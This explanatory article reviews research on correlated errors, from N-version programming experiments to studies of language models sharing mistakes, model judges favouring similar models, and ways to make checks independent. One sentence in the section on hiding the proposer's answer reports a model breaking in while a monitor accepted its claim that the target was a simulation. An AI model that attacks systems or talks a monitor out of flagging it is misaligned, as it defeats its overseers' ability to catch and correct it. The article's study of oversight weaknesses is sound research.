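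Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the larger angle, while the reference program measured the smaller one. The Gemini programs therefore counted as wrong in the experiment, although they followed a reasonable reading of the text.

In the Project on Diverse Software, a European experiment from the 1980s, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. When the researchers ran the three programs against one another, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five faults each appeared in only one program, so the other two could outvote it. Two more each appeared in two programs, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer.

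Comparing programs can reveal an ambiguity in the specification if the programmers interpret it differently. If they all make the same wrong guess, the programs agree and the comparison misses the error. Knight and Leveson reduced this risk by using a specification that an earlier project had corrected. When a student's question revealed a general flaw in the specification, they emailed the answer to all the students. The programs still shared faults, and Knight and Leveson did not think any of these came from the specification, so clearing up ambiguities does not by itself make programs fail independently.

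Keeping teams apart can also make errors in the requirements harder to find. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against multiple software versions for its 777 airliner partly for this reason. Separate versions would have restricted conversations between programmers and the engineers who designed the aircraft's systems, and Boeing relied on those conversations to catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus did use different software versions on its A320, A330 and A340.

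### Twelve models on 224 problems

The launch program is a single task, and a different one might not contain a mistake that is so easy to make. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, using three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded any program that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. A program or a vote counted as correct on a problem only if it passed every test.

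Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three programs voting together and 0.91 for five. The researchers also calculated how much voting would have raised reliability if the programs had failed independently. Five programs achieved 44% of that gain, which implies that five programs failing independently would have reached about 0.95. The percentage was nearly the same for three programs.

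Mixing models helped most. Five programs from the same model achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Using one language instead of several reduced the gain from 44% to 37% of what was possible. Prompt style made almost no difference, so asking the same model for a "creative" solution is a poor substitute for asking another model.

The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, which required tracing connections across a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most made the same basic mistake of relying on overall properties, such as the grid's size, and ignoring where the values were. Someone looking only at the test results might have taken the failures for unrelated errors. On another problem, many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs.

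These percentages may not apply to other models or tasks. The researchers left out the largest models available, partly because of cost, and chose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models in an existing collection. Contest problems are also unusually clear, and the researchers expect independence to be even harder to achieve in ordinary software, where requirements are often vague.

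### Several versions or one good one

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that money is better spent on several versions of a program than on a single one. He accepted that the versions do not fail independently, but calculated that three programs of ordinary quality, voting together, would be more reliable than one state-of-the-art program. He also expected the advantage to grow as developers aimed for higher reliability.

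Littlewood and colleagues tested that last claim in their 2000 paper. In the Knight–Leveson data, the average program failed 19 times as often as the average group of three. They removed the worst program to imitate a better development process, and the ratio fell to 11. Removing the four worst lowered it to 7. The ratio then rose, reaching 92 after they had removed 15 programs, but by then two of the remaining programs failed together on only about four inputs.

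Data from the NASA experiment suggested the opposite. Its researchers tested the programs under six conditions, some of which simulated faulty sensors. Under the condition in which the programs were most reliable, a single program failed only about twice as often as a group of three. Under one of the harder conditions, a single program failed 64 times as often as a group. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They argue against Hatton that nobody can tell in advance whether the benefit of voting will grow or shrink as the programs improve, so a general rule in favour of several versions is unsafe.

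Others firmly favor a single version. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes an analysis by Lui Sha, who compared spending a fixed budget on one program with splitting it among three and found that one program was almost always the better choice.

With coding agents, a second or third program now costs very little. But both 2026 experiments suggest that choosing the right program can matter more than voting. In the repeat of the Knight–Leveson experiment, Codex wrote 11 of the 48 programs, and none of those 11 failed. In the study of contest problems, the open-weight model GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98 on its own, and no combination of models did better.

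However, a developer does not always know which program is best, and voting gives some protection against picking the worst. Finding the best one requires a large set of tests with trustworthy answers. The 200 acceptance tests were not enough, because the program that later failed 10,469 times had passed them all.

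## How often language models make the same mistake

Most questions that people ask a language model have no trusted answer to compare with the model's, so people who want to check a response ask again. The second answer is a better check the less often it shares a mistake with the first, and since 2025 several research groups have measured how often this happens.

### Three ways of asking again

The cheapest way to check a model's answer is to sample the model several times and take the most common answer. Another is to ask a second model whether the answer is correct, which developers call using a model as a judge. The most expensive is to put the question to several models and accept the majority's answer.

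Repeated sampling misses the errors a model makes every time, as Jin and colleagues found with business documents. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, repeatedly sampled the best model in a group and found an error correlation of 0.80 between its attempts, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates these repeated errors from those that vary between attempts. Fifteen models made rough numerical estimates, several times per question. After the researchers subtracted each model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between attempts (−0.01 to 0.03), so averaging many attempts would remove them. But the average errors correlated at 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 when the researchers limited the effect of extreme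 values. Averaging across all 15 models did not reduce this shared error, although it would have reduced independent errors by a factor of nearly four.

### Different models, same wrong option

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes, mostly using answers collected by two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

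Some of this agreement arises because models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on their errors more often. But accurate models also agreed on their errors more often than weak ones, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

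These rates cover only the questions that both models missed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a broader measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares how often two models agree on all questions with how often they would agree if they erred independently:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

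Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they err independently, they are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and they pick the same wrong option by chance in a third of the cases where both are wrong. Their expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A CAPA of zero means the models agree only as often as their accuracies predict. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

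Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises with capability, so the mistakes that better models still make are more alike. The models in both 2025 papers are now well behind the best current models, but this trend gives no reason to expect newer models to share fewer of their mistakes.

### What a shared mistake does to a judge

A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it would have answered itself. Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 questions right, and the model it marks gets 60 right. The model's 40 errors include 18 of the judge's 20, because both tend to fail on hard questions. Both are then right on 58 questions. If they also give the same wrong answer to 60% of the 18 questions they both miss, the judge marks about 11 wrong answers as correct and gives the model a score of 69 instead of 60.

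Kim and colleagues simulated language models judging one another by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

A judge from another company can still favor models that answer as it does. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark models' free-text answers to questions the models had also answered as multiple choice. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. The bias also extended beyond relatives. Among models of equal accuracy, every judge gave higher marks to those whose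 answers resembled its own, with correlations between similarity and marks of 0.35 to 0.65.

### What a panel of nine is worth

Survey statisticians have long had a formula for the value of correlated answers, and it applies to panels of models. Suppose every judge's error score (1 or 0) has variance v and every pair of judges has error correlation φ. The average of k scores then has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, while the average of n independent scores has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

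n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer was the most common choice among 100 people. The average correlation over the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, so the panel was worth

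9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes.

The first five judges already provide about 1.95 independent votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, or 2.56, so even a thousand judges with the same correlation would provide fewer than three independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) later measured between 1.97 and 2.23 votes from a panel of 32 on the same kinds of task.

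Kohli also compared the panel's accuracy with that of its best member, and with a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently:

| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Independent votes (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the more plausible of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
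| Choosing the better of two responses | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main set the average judge scored 67.5%, so a user who doesn't know which judge is best and would otherwise pick one at random gains 4.5 points from the vote. The gap to the last column is far larger and is caused by correlation.

A panel of judges can be more accurate than any of its members even when it is worth only two or three independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 judge configurations that checked labels on products for sale online. Their average correlation was 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any one of them. The formula for this vote count measures how much averaging steadies the error rate, but not how much the judges differ in accuracy. A panel gains most when its members are about equally accurate.

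The number also depends on what the panel is for. Li and colleagues measured how well their 32 judges reproduced the spread of opinion among the human annotators, rather than just the most common answer. By that measure, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task.

Unanimous votes matter most to someone who relies on agreement. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 main items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels, so a check for unanimity would have flagged them. Some of these 51 failures are debatable, since 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most.

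### Questions that every model gets wrong

No voting method could have got those 51 items right, because a vote picks one of the members' answers and every member was wrong. The same is true of a router, a program that decides which model should handle each question. Chen writes β for the all-wrong rate and points out that no vote or router can be right more often than 1 − β. For the nine judges that limit is 94.9%.

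The limit does not apply to a system that produces a new answer, for example by averaging. If two models estimate a quantity at 80 and 120 and the truth is 100, both are wrong but their average is right. Averaging helps this way only when errors fall on both sides of the truth, and in the study of rough estimates the models tended to miss in the same direction.

It is tempting to estimate β from the correlations between pairs of models, which researchers report more often. Chen proves that this can't work with three or more models. The following table shows two pools of three models, each answering the same four questions:

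| Question | Models that err in pool A | Models that err in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both pools, each model gets half the questions wrong and each pair errs together on one question in four. That is the rate expected from independent errors, so every pairwise correlation is zero and the formula gives three effective votes. But β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, is zero in pool A and 25% in pool B. A perfect router would therefore score 100% with pool A and 75% with pool B, while a majority vote would score 25% with pool A and 75% with pool B. Pairwise correlation therefore does not determine either score.

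In a large pool, β depends heavily on questions that no model can answer correctly. Suppose every model gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and each model errs independently on 20% of the rest. Two models are then both wrong on 8.8% of questions. Ten models are all wrong on 5.0%, and adding more makes almost no difference. A statistical model fitted only to pairs cannot represent that fixed 5%, and will usually predict that β keeps falling towards zero as models are added.

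Chen looked for this pattern in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 had answered the same 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. They were all wrong on the same 17, so β was 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model scored 83.6%, so a perfect router could gain at most 11.2 points over it. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted a β of only 2.3%.

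The format of a question affects β too. In a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions from a test called GPQA, each question was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models to answer in their own words, all 18 failed on 10 of 79 questions. Guessing explains at least part of the difference. If 52 models each pick one of four options at random, the chance that all of them miss a given question is less than one in a million, so a large pool can have a β near zero on questions that none of its models can answer without guessing. The free-text figure also depends on the marking. Five models judged the answers by majority vote. Accepting an answer if any one of the five judged it correct would reduce the 10 failures to 3, while requiring all five to agree would raise them to 19.

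### Whether the answer key is at fault

An error in the answer key can look like a question that every model gets wrong. If the key gives B, the correct answer is C and all 67 models answer C, the marking program records 67 errors. Faulty reference answers are therefore concentrated among the questions marked wrong for every model, even if the key is very good overall. If 1% of the reference answers were wrong, about three of the 330 MATH-500 questions would be affected, which could account for nearly a fifth of the 17 that every model was marked as getting wrong.

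Chen does not report auditing the MATH-500 answer key or checking the 17 questions by hand. If ten of them were faulty, β would fall to about 2%, and most of the excess over the pairwise prediction would disappear. Grading programs can also introduce errors. An earlier version of Chen's grader misread wordy answers and got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points. Chen then regraded everything.

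Programming problems provide better evidence, because Chen kept only those whose known correct solution passed the tests used on the models' programs. All 18 models failed the same 5 of the 63 remaining problems. Wrong answer keys therefore cannot explain all joint failures, though five problems are too few to measure well how often such failures occur.

The study of rough estimates did include an audit, which flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible errors in the answer key. Removing them changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%, which suggests that errors in the key have little effect on the correlations, since those draw on every question. The audit is weaker evidence about β, which depends on a handful of questions selected for a pattern that a faulty key also produces.

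### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) examines the questions that every model missed. Fifteen models answered the benchmark's 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. On five questions, all 15 were wrong. One of these referred to a government resolution that the models had not been given, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point that legal scholars dispute. On the other two, the correct option was of the "both" or "none" type, which the models tended to avoid. At least three of the five failures may therefore be due more to the question than to the models. Another question, which only one model got right, had a self-contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)".

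At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so questions that every model missed hardly limited the vote's accuracy. Yet a majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% alone. Much as in pool A, the vote lost 14 points on questions where one or more correct models were outvoted. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

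Manrique and colleagues attribute the gap between the vote and the ceiling to correlated errors, and the figures mostly support this explanation. If the 15 models, whose accuracy averaged 0.746, had erred independently, a majority would have been correct about 98% of the time. But unequal ability also matters for the comparison with Gemini, because the weakest model, with an accuracy of 0.577, counted as much in the vote as the strongest. The vote was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models.

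Chen found the same drawback in smaller groups. Across all 455 possible groups of three models from a pool of 15, the majority vote was less accurate than the group's best member by an average of 2 percentage points on an easier mix of questions and 10 points on a harder set.

### Shared blind spots or hard questions

These correlations don't show why the models err together. The cause may simply be that some questions are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of separately written programs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions are easy and 100 are hard. Two unrelated models each err on 2% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, so each makes 78 errors. If they err independently on any given question, both are wrong on about 36 questions, nearly all of them hard.

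A null model describes how often language models would err together if nothing linked them except the factors it includes. A null model that includes only the two error rates predicts 0.078 × 0.078 × 1,000, or about 6 joint errors, and relative to it the language models have an error correlation of 0.42. One that includes which questions are hard predicts all 36 joint errors, so the correlation relative to it is zero.

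Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed how much the choice matters by reanalysing both leaderboards from the study by Kim and colleagues. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers. They used item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing candidates who sit tests of varying difficulty. It gives the probability of a correct response as

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d),

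where θ is the model's ability, d sets how easy the item is, a sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A computer estimates all these values from the pattern of right and wrong answers. After this adjustment most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

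Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty by treating every answer option as a separate item, so an option that many models wrongly choose also counts as hard. Their null model can therefore account for much of the agreement on wrong options that the 2025 study found.

A second experiment showed how the method can hide a real connection. When Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training data. As the researchers added models from other companies, the correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared. If every model in a sample has the same misconception about a question, the method can only record the question as hard, because the sample has no models without the misconception to show that it is easy for others. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain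 away any pattern of agreement. For the Helm data, they say they cannot tell whether the models are unrelated or too alike for the method to detect their connection.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found a similar drop in a collection of 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between models was 0.498, and the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. But only about 4% of the possible pairs shared enough questions to compare. When ten models answered the same 1,500 new questions, a small correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families. Low correlation on ordinary questions offers little protection when every model receives the same bad input. In a separate stress test, joint failures became 4.3 times as common when Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions.

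Kohli reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that difficulty explains little of the correlation between judges' errors. The simulation of independent votes already accounted for difficulty by sorting the items into three levels according to how much the 100 people had disagreed. This explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap on the main set, or 13.5% with ten levels. In another test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of the same level, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between the judges' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

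A comparison with people supports this without relying on broad levels. For each item, Kohli drew ten human answers at random. The draws are independent by construction, so only differences between items can make their errors correlate. The ten draws were worth 5.8 votes on the main set, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. The models' correlation was nearly five times as high.

Kohli measures difficulty by human disagreement, whereas the other two studies estimate it from the models' own failures. If people find a sentence pair easy but nearly all models get it wrong, Kohli's method treats the shared failure as a link between the models, while item response theory treats it as a sign that the question is hard. Both sets of results can therefore be right. Models share many errors that human disagreement does not predict, but little correlation remains once difficulty is estimated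 from the models' own failures. Kohli's 6.8% understates the contribution of difficulty because it leaves out questions that are hard for models in general but easy for people.

Someone who accepts an answer because two models agree needs the simpler comparison, which doesn't adjust for difficulty, because they usually can't tell in advance which questions are hard for models. In the example with 1,000 questions, 36 wrong answers pass the check instead of the 6 that independence would predict. Those errors are equally harmful whether they come from difficulty or shared training, so the difficulty-adjusted correlation of zero would be falsely reassuring.

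Even the unadjusted correlation does not transfer well from a benchmark to another workload. Without the 100 hard questions, the same two models would have a correlation of zero and would both be wrong on one question in 2,500. Users can get a more relevant figure by checking a sample of the models' matching answers to their own questions and calculating the percentage that are wrong. Of the nine judges' unanimous answers, 9.1% were wrong.

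The adjusted correlation helps in deciding whether to replace one of the models. If certain questions are hard for every available model, swapping one for another of similar ability will help little. If two models share a misconception from their training, a model with different training might catch it.

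## Ways to make two checks more independent

False agreement depends on how often each check errs and how strongly their errors correlate, and a remedy can reduce either. Hiding the proposer's answer or giving the checker different evidence mainly lowers the correlation. Switching to another model family or choosing a panel for its variety also lowers it, though so far only modestly. Choosing a more accurate checker lowers the error rate. Sending disagreements to a person doesn't change the checks' error rates or correlation, but it gives that person a chance to correct the errors that the disagreements expose.

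### Hiding the proposer's answer

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order and works out the dose alone. In a primed check, the first nurse has already mentioned something the second should verify, such as the drug or the dose.

Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses at an Australian children's hospital giving 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of them. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, 92.5% of those doses received a primed check and only 1.0% an independent one. The rest had an incomplete check or none. Double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, including breaches of hospital rules on giving medicines, and the others had 71. The primed checks therefore brought no measurable benefit, although each took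 more than six minutes of the second nurse's time. The study can't show whether independent checks work better, because only 36 doses received one.

When policy let nurses decide whether to have a dose double-checked, the double-checked doses had fewer errors, 29 per 100 compared with 37 per 100 for the others. Nurses may have asked for a check when they had doubts about a dose, and a colleague may take such a request more seriously than a routine one.

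A check can also fail even when it covers the right step. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the nurses reached the double-check, and the nurses caught none of them. In 14 of these cases, they checked the step that contained the error and passed it.

Nurses have reasons for not following the rule. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, found that nurses lacked the time and colleagues to do independent checks, and often saw little point in them. One nurse said of a dose that had not changed for three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

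Blind checks are easier to enforce in software than on a hospital ward. A developer can start the second model in a fresh session, give it the source documents without the first model's answer or reasoning, and use code to compare the answers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a monitor would have missed one real break-in by a model because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the target was a simulation. But a blind checker has to solve the problem again, which may take as much work as the first solution. Blind checks are also hard to apply to essays, since two good essays on the same question may not share a sentence.

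### What AI help does to human checkers

People also become weaker checks when they see a model's suggestions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. At least three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's. Some groups worked without suggestions, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model in random order, each with a short rationale.

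Unaided groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but groups with suggestions were right on only 20.6%. On questions that Sonnet got right, the suggestions raised the groups' accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Overall accuracy therefore barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, which hid the harm on the questions Sonnet got wrong. These figures imply that the error correlation between the groups and Sonnet rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6. The correlation between Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60, so groups that saw the suggestions were about as independent of Sonnet as Gemini was.

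A second kind of help had a similar effect. Gemini split each question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, leaving people to edit them and do the rest. On one set of questions it filled in 96% of the answers. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Letting people choose from a list of candidate answers did not solve the problem. On a set of questions about detecting lies, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than chance. They did not know which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they presumably found the same wrong answer convincing.

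Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. On two of the eight question sets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they advised people. Still, both kinds of help raised accuracy where the model was right and lowered it where the model was wrong.

An AI can still help people check its answer without showing it to them. Shi and colleagues point to earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice.

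### Choosing a model from another family

A model family is a group of models that share a developer and much of their design. Developers often assume that a checker from another family will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The largest had more than 200 times as many parameters as the smallest.

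Every model judged true and false claims from the same five datasets. For the main comparison, the researchers used probes instead of written answers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a text. One type, the mass-mean probe, compares the activations with their averages for true and for false claims. The other uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

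| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing across families lowered the correlation with both types of probe. But false agreement fell by less than one percentage point with one type and rose by half a point with the other.

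This is partly because two families contained only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs, which made those pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left out the two models, the error rates became nearly equal. With mass-mean probes, the correlation still fell from 0.36 in same-family pairs to 0.30 in cross-family pairs, but false agreement again fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, false agreement was 8.4% for both kinds of pair.

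The gain is so small because greater independence reduces only one of the two terms in the formula for false agreement. With mass-mean probes, the term due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims. The term that independent errors would produce stayed at about 5%, and would have remained even if the checker's errors had been completely independent.

False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29% depending on the models and the dataset. So a developer learns more from testing a particular pair on suitable questions than from knowing who made the models.

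The probes reduced false agreement entirely through better accuracy. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the models' yes/no answers to accept as many claims as the mass-mean probes did, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes, even though the correlation was slightly higher for the probes (0.28 compared with 0.25). The comparison favours the probes because the researchers trained only the probes on labelled claims. The models also answered without reasoning first, and models that reason may share fewer or more errors.

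### Testing for shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires an answer key, which developers rarely have for real work. Gorbett and colleagues measure some of it without one. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and put the claims to each model separately. One pair is "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both has made an error, and a program can detect the contradiction without knowing which number is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one.

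Here are some of the ways two models might respond:

| Model 1 accepts | Model 2 accepts | Do both accept the false claim? | Does the test prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smaller" only | "Smaller" only | No | No shared error to find |
| Both claims | Both claims | Yes | Yes |
| Both claims | "Larger" only | Yes | No |
| "Larger" only | "Larger" only | Yes | No |

The share of pairs on which both models accept both claims is therefore a lower bound on the rate of false agreement. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs both also accept the true claim. The test then shows that the rate is at least 6%, but the actual rate is 10%.

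The most serious gap is in the last row, where both models are consistently wrong. If 61 were larger than 72, the same answers would be consistently right. No calculation from the answers alone can distinguish these cases, however many pairs the models judge. The test can't give a useful maximum for the number of shared errors either, since any claim that both models accept could in principle be false.

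With the models' plain yes/no answers, the test caught between 71% and 98% of false agreements, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' tendency to answer yes, which leads them to accept both a claim and its opposite. Correcting for that tendency lowered the range to between 30% and 78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the range was 5% to 77%. Training a model to answer opposites consistently can therefore bring the test's result close to zero without removing the errors, so a low result is no evidence that two models are independent.

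The claims also have to contradict each other. "Some of the invoices are late" and "Some of the invoices are on time" can both be true, so two models that accept both may be right. In the study, the datasets supplied suitable pairs, but a developer would have to write them or check pairs written by a model.

### Picking a panel by measured diversity

A developer who can choose among dozens of models could look for ones that work differently, whoever made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured such differences with a file compressor, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two models' answers have patterns in common, compressing them as one file saves space. Let C be the compressed length of a text, and xy the answers x and y joined together. The distance between the answers is

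(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 850 bytes together, the distance is (850 − 400)/500, or 0.9. If they compress to 600 bytes together, it is 0.4.

Answers can also seem close just because they have similar lengths or use the same characters. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou scrambled the bytes in each answer and measured the distances again. They kept only the part of the original distance that the distances between scrambled answers did not predict.

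They applied the measure to 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then scored all 501,942 possible panels of five. The 200 most diverse panels took a majority vote on questions from ten unrelated benchmarks. Per 100 questions, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct ones, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for other panels whose members were equally accurate. The remaining questions had no majority answer. Since the members were no more accurate, the gain must come from less overlap between their errors.

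Removing one wrong answer in ten is a useful gain for a method that needs no answer key, but it is small, partly because the available models are so alike. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning removed fewer wrong answers than choosing them by compression. Requiring four of the five members to agree did not increase the benefit. Under that rule, the diverse panels left more questions unanswered and were right no more often on those they answered.

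*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same panel but changes how much each judge's score counts. It uses the way the scores vary together to separate the judges' response to an answer's quality from their response to something else they all notice, such as its length. It then gives more weight to the judges that follow quality more closely. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining the scores.

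However, the *CARE* method has to identify which shared influence on the judges is quality, and it normally picks the strongest. If length sways the judges more than quality does, the method will treat length as quality. A small set of human-rated answers can show which influence is quality. Without one, the method works only when quality can safely be assumed to be the strongest influence.

### Changing the method or the evidence

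Two checks that read the same document can fail together even if their designs have nothing in common. Suppose a company uses models to read the rent from scanned leases. On 3% of the scans, the figure is so blurred that every model misreads it, and each model independently misreads 2% of the legible scans. Two models reading the same scans are then both wrong on about 3.0% of leases. If the second check takes the rent from bank statements instead, and errs just as often but for unrelated reasons, both are wrong on only 0.24%. The improvement comes entirely from lower correlation, since neither check is more accurate. The improvement disappears if someone used the misread figure to set up the payments.

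Replacing a model with code can lower both terms, because a program makes no random slips in arithmetic and shares none of the model's training. In theory, the correlation can even become negative, as it can with programs deliberately written by different methods.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) supports changing the evidence judges see rather than adding more judges. The researchers planted single errors in the work of AI agents that used a simulated patient-record system. Combining six judges raised a score for telling faulty actions from correct ones only from 0.81 to 0.85, because the judges made largely the same errors. The researchers recommend showing judges the record system's responses, not only the agent's final answer or reasoning, and adding fixed rules that find missing steps and mismatches between what the agent reported and what it did.

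People can contribute a different method as well as different evidence. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), AI agents often diagnosed problems by examining code and logs, while the human on the team judged whether the results made physical sense. In one case the human noticed the measurements drifting towards one type of crystal-like structure and away from another, which led the agents to find and correct a bias in how they chose what to measure. The human caught only 12% to 26% of the errors made by one group of agents, but a second reading of the code might not have revealed this bias.

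A developer can also change the question. For example, the developer can ask a second model which invoice lines are taxable and at what rate, then have a program calculate the tax, rather than ask the model whether 1,250 euros is correct. The model then doesn't see the proposed answer and only has to classify the lines. Another option is to ask about both a claim and its opposite, which exposes a model that says yes too easily. Just rewording a request helps much less, as Nogueira and colleagues found with programming-contest problems.

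### Using disagreement as a signal

When two checks disagree, the system can withhold the answer and ask a person. This catches only the errors that cause a disagreement. In the study of 15 open-weight models, the second probe disagreed with about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. Both probes made the other 60%, so no disagreement would have alerted a reviewer.

A larger panel exposes more errors but creates more work. If a person reviewed every sentence pair on which Kohli's nine judges disagreed, that would mean 681 reviews per 1,000 pairs, and 29 wrong answers would still pass. That much review may be acceptable for medical decisions, but probably not for sorting customer emails.

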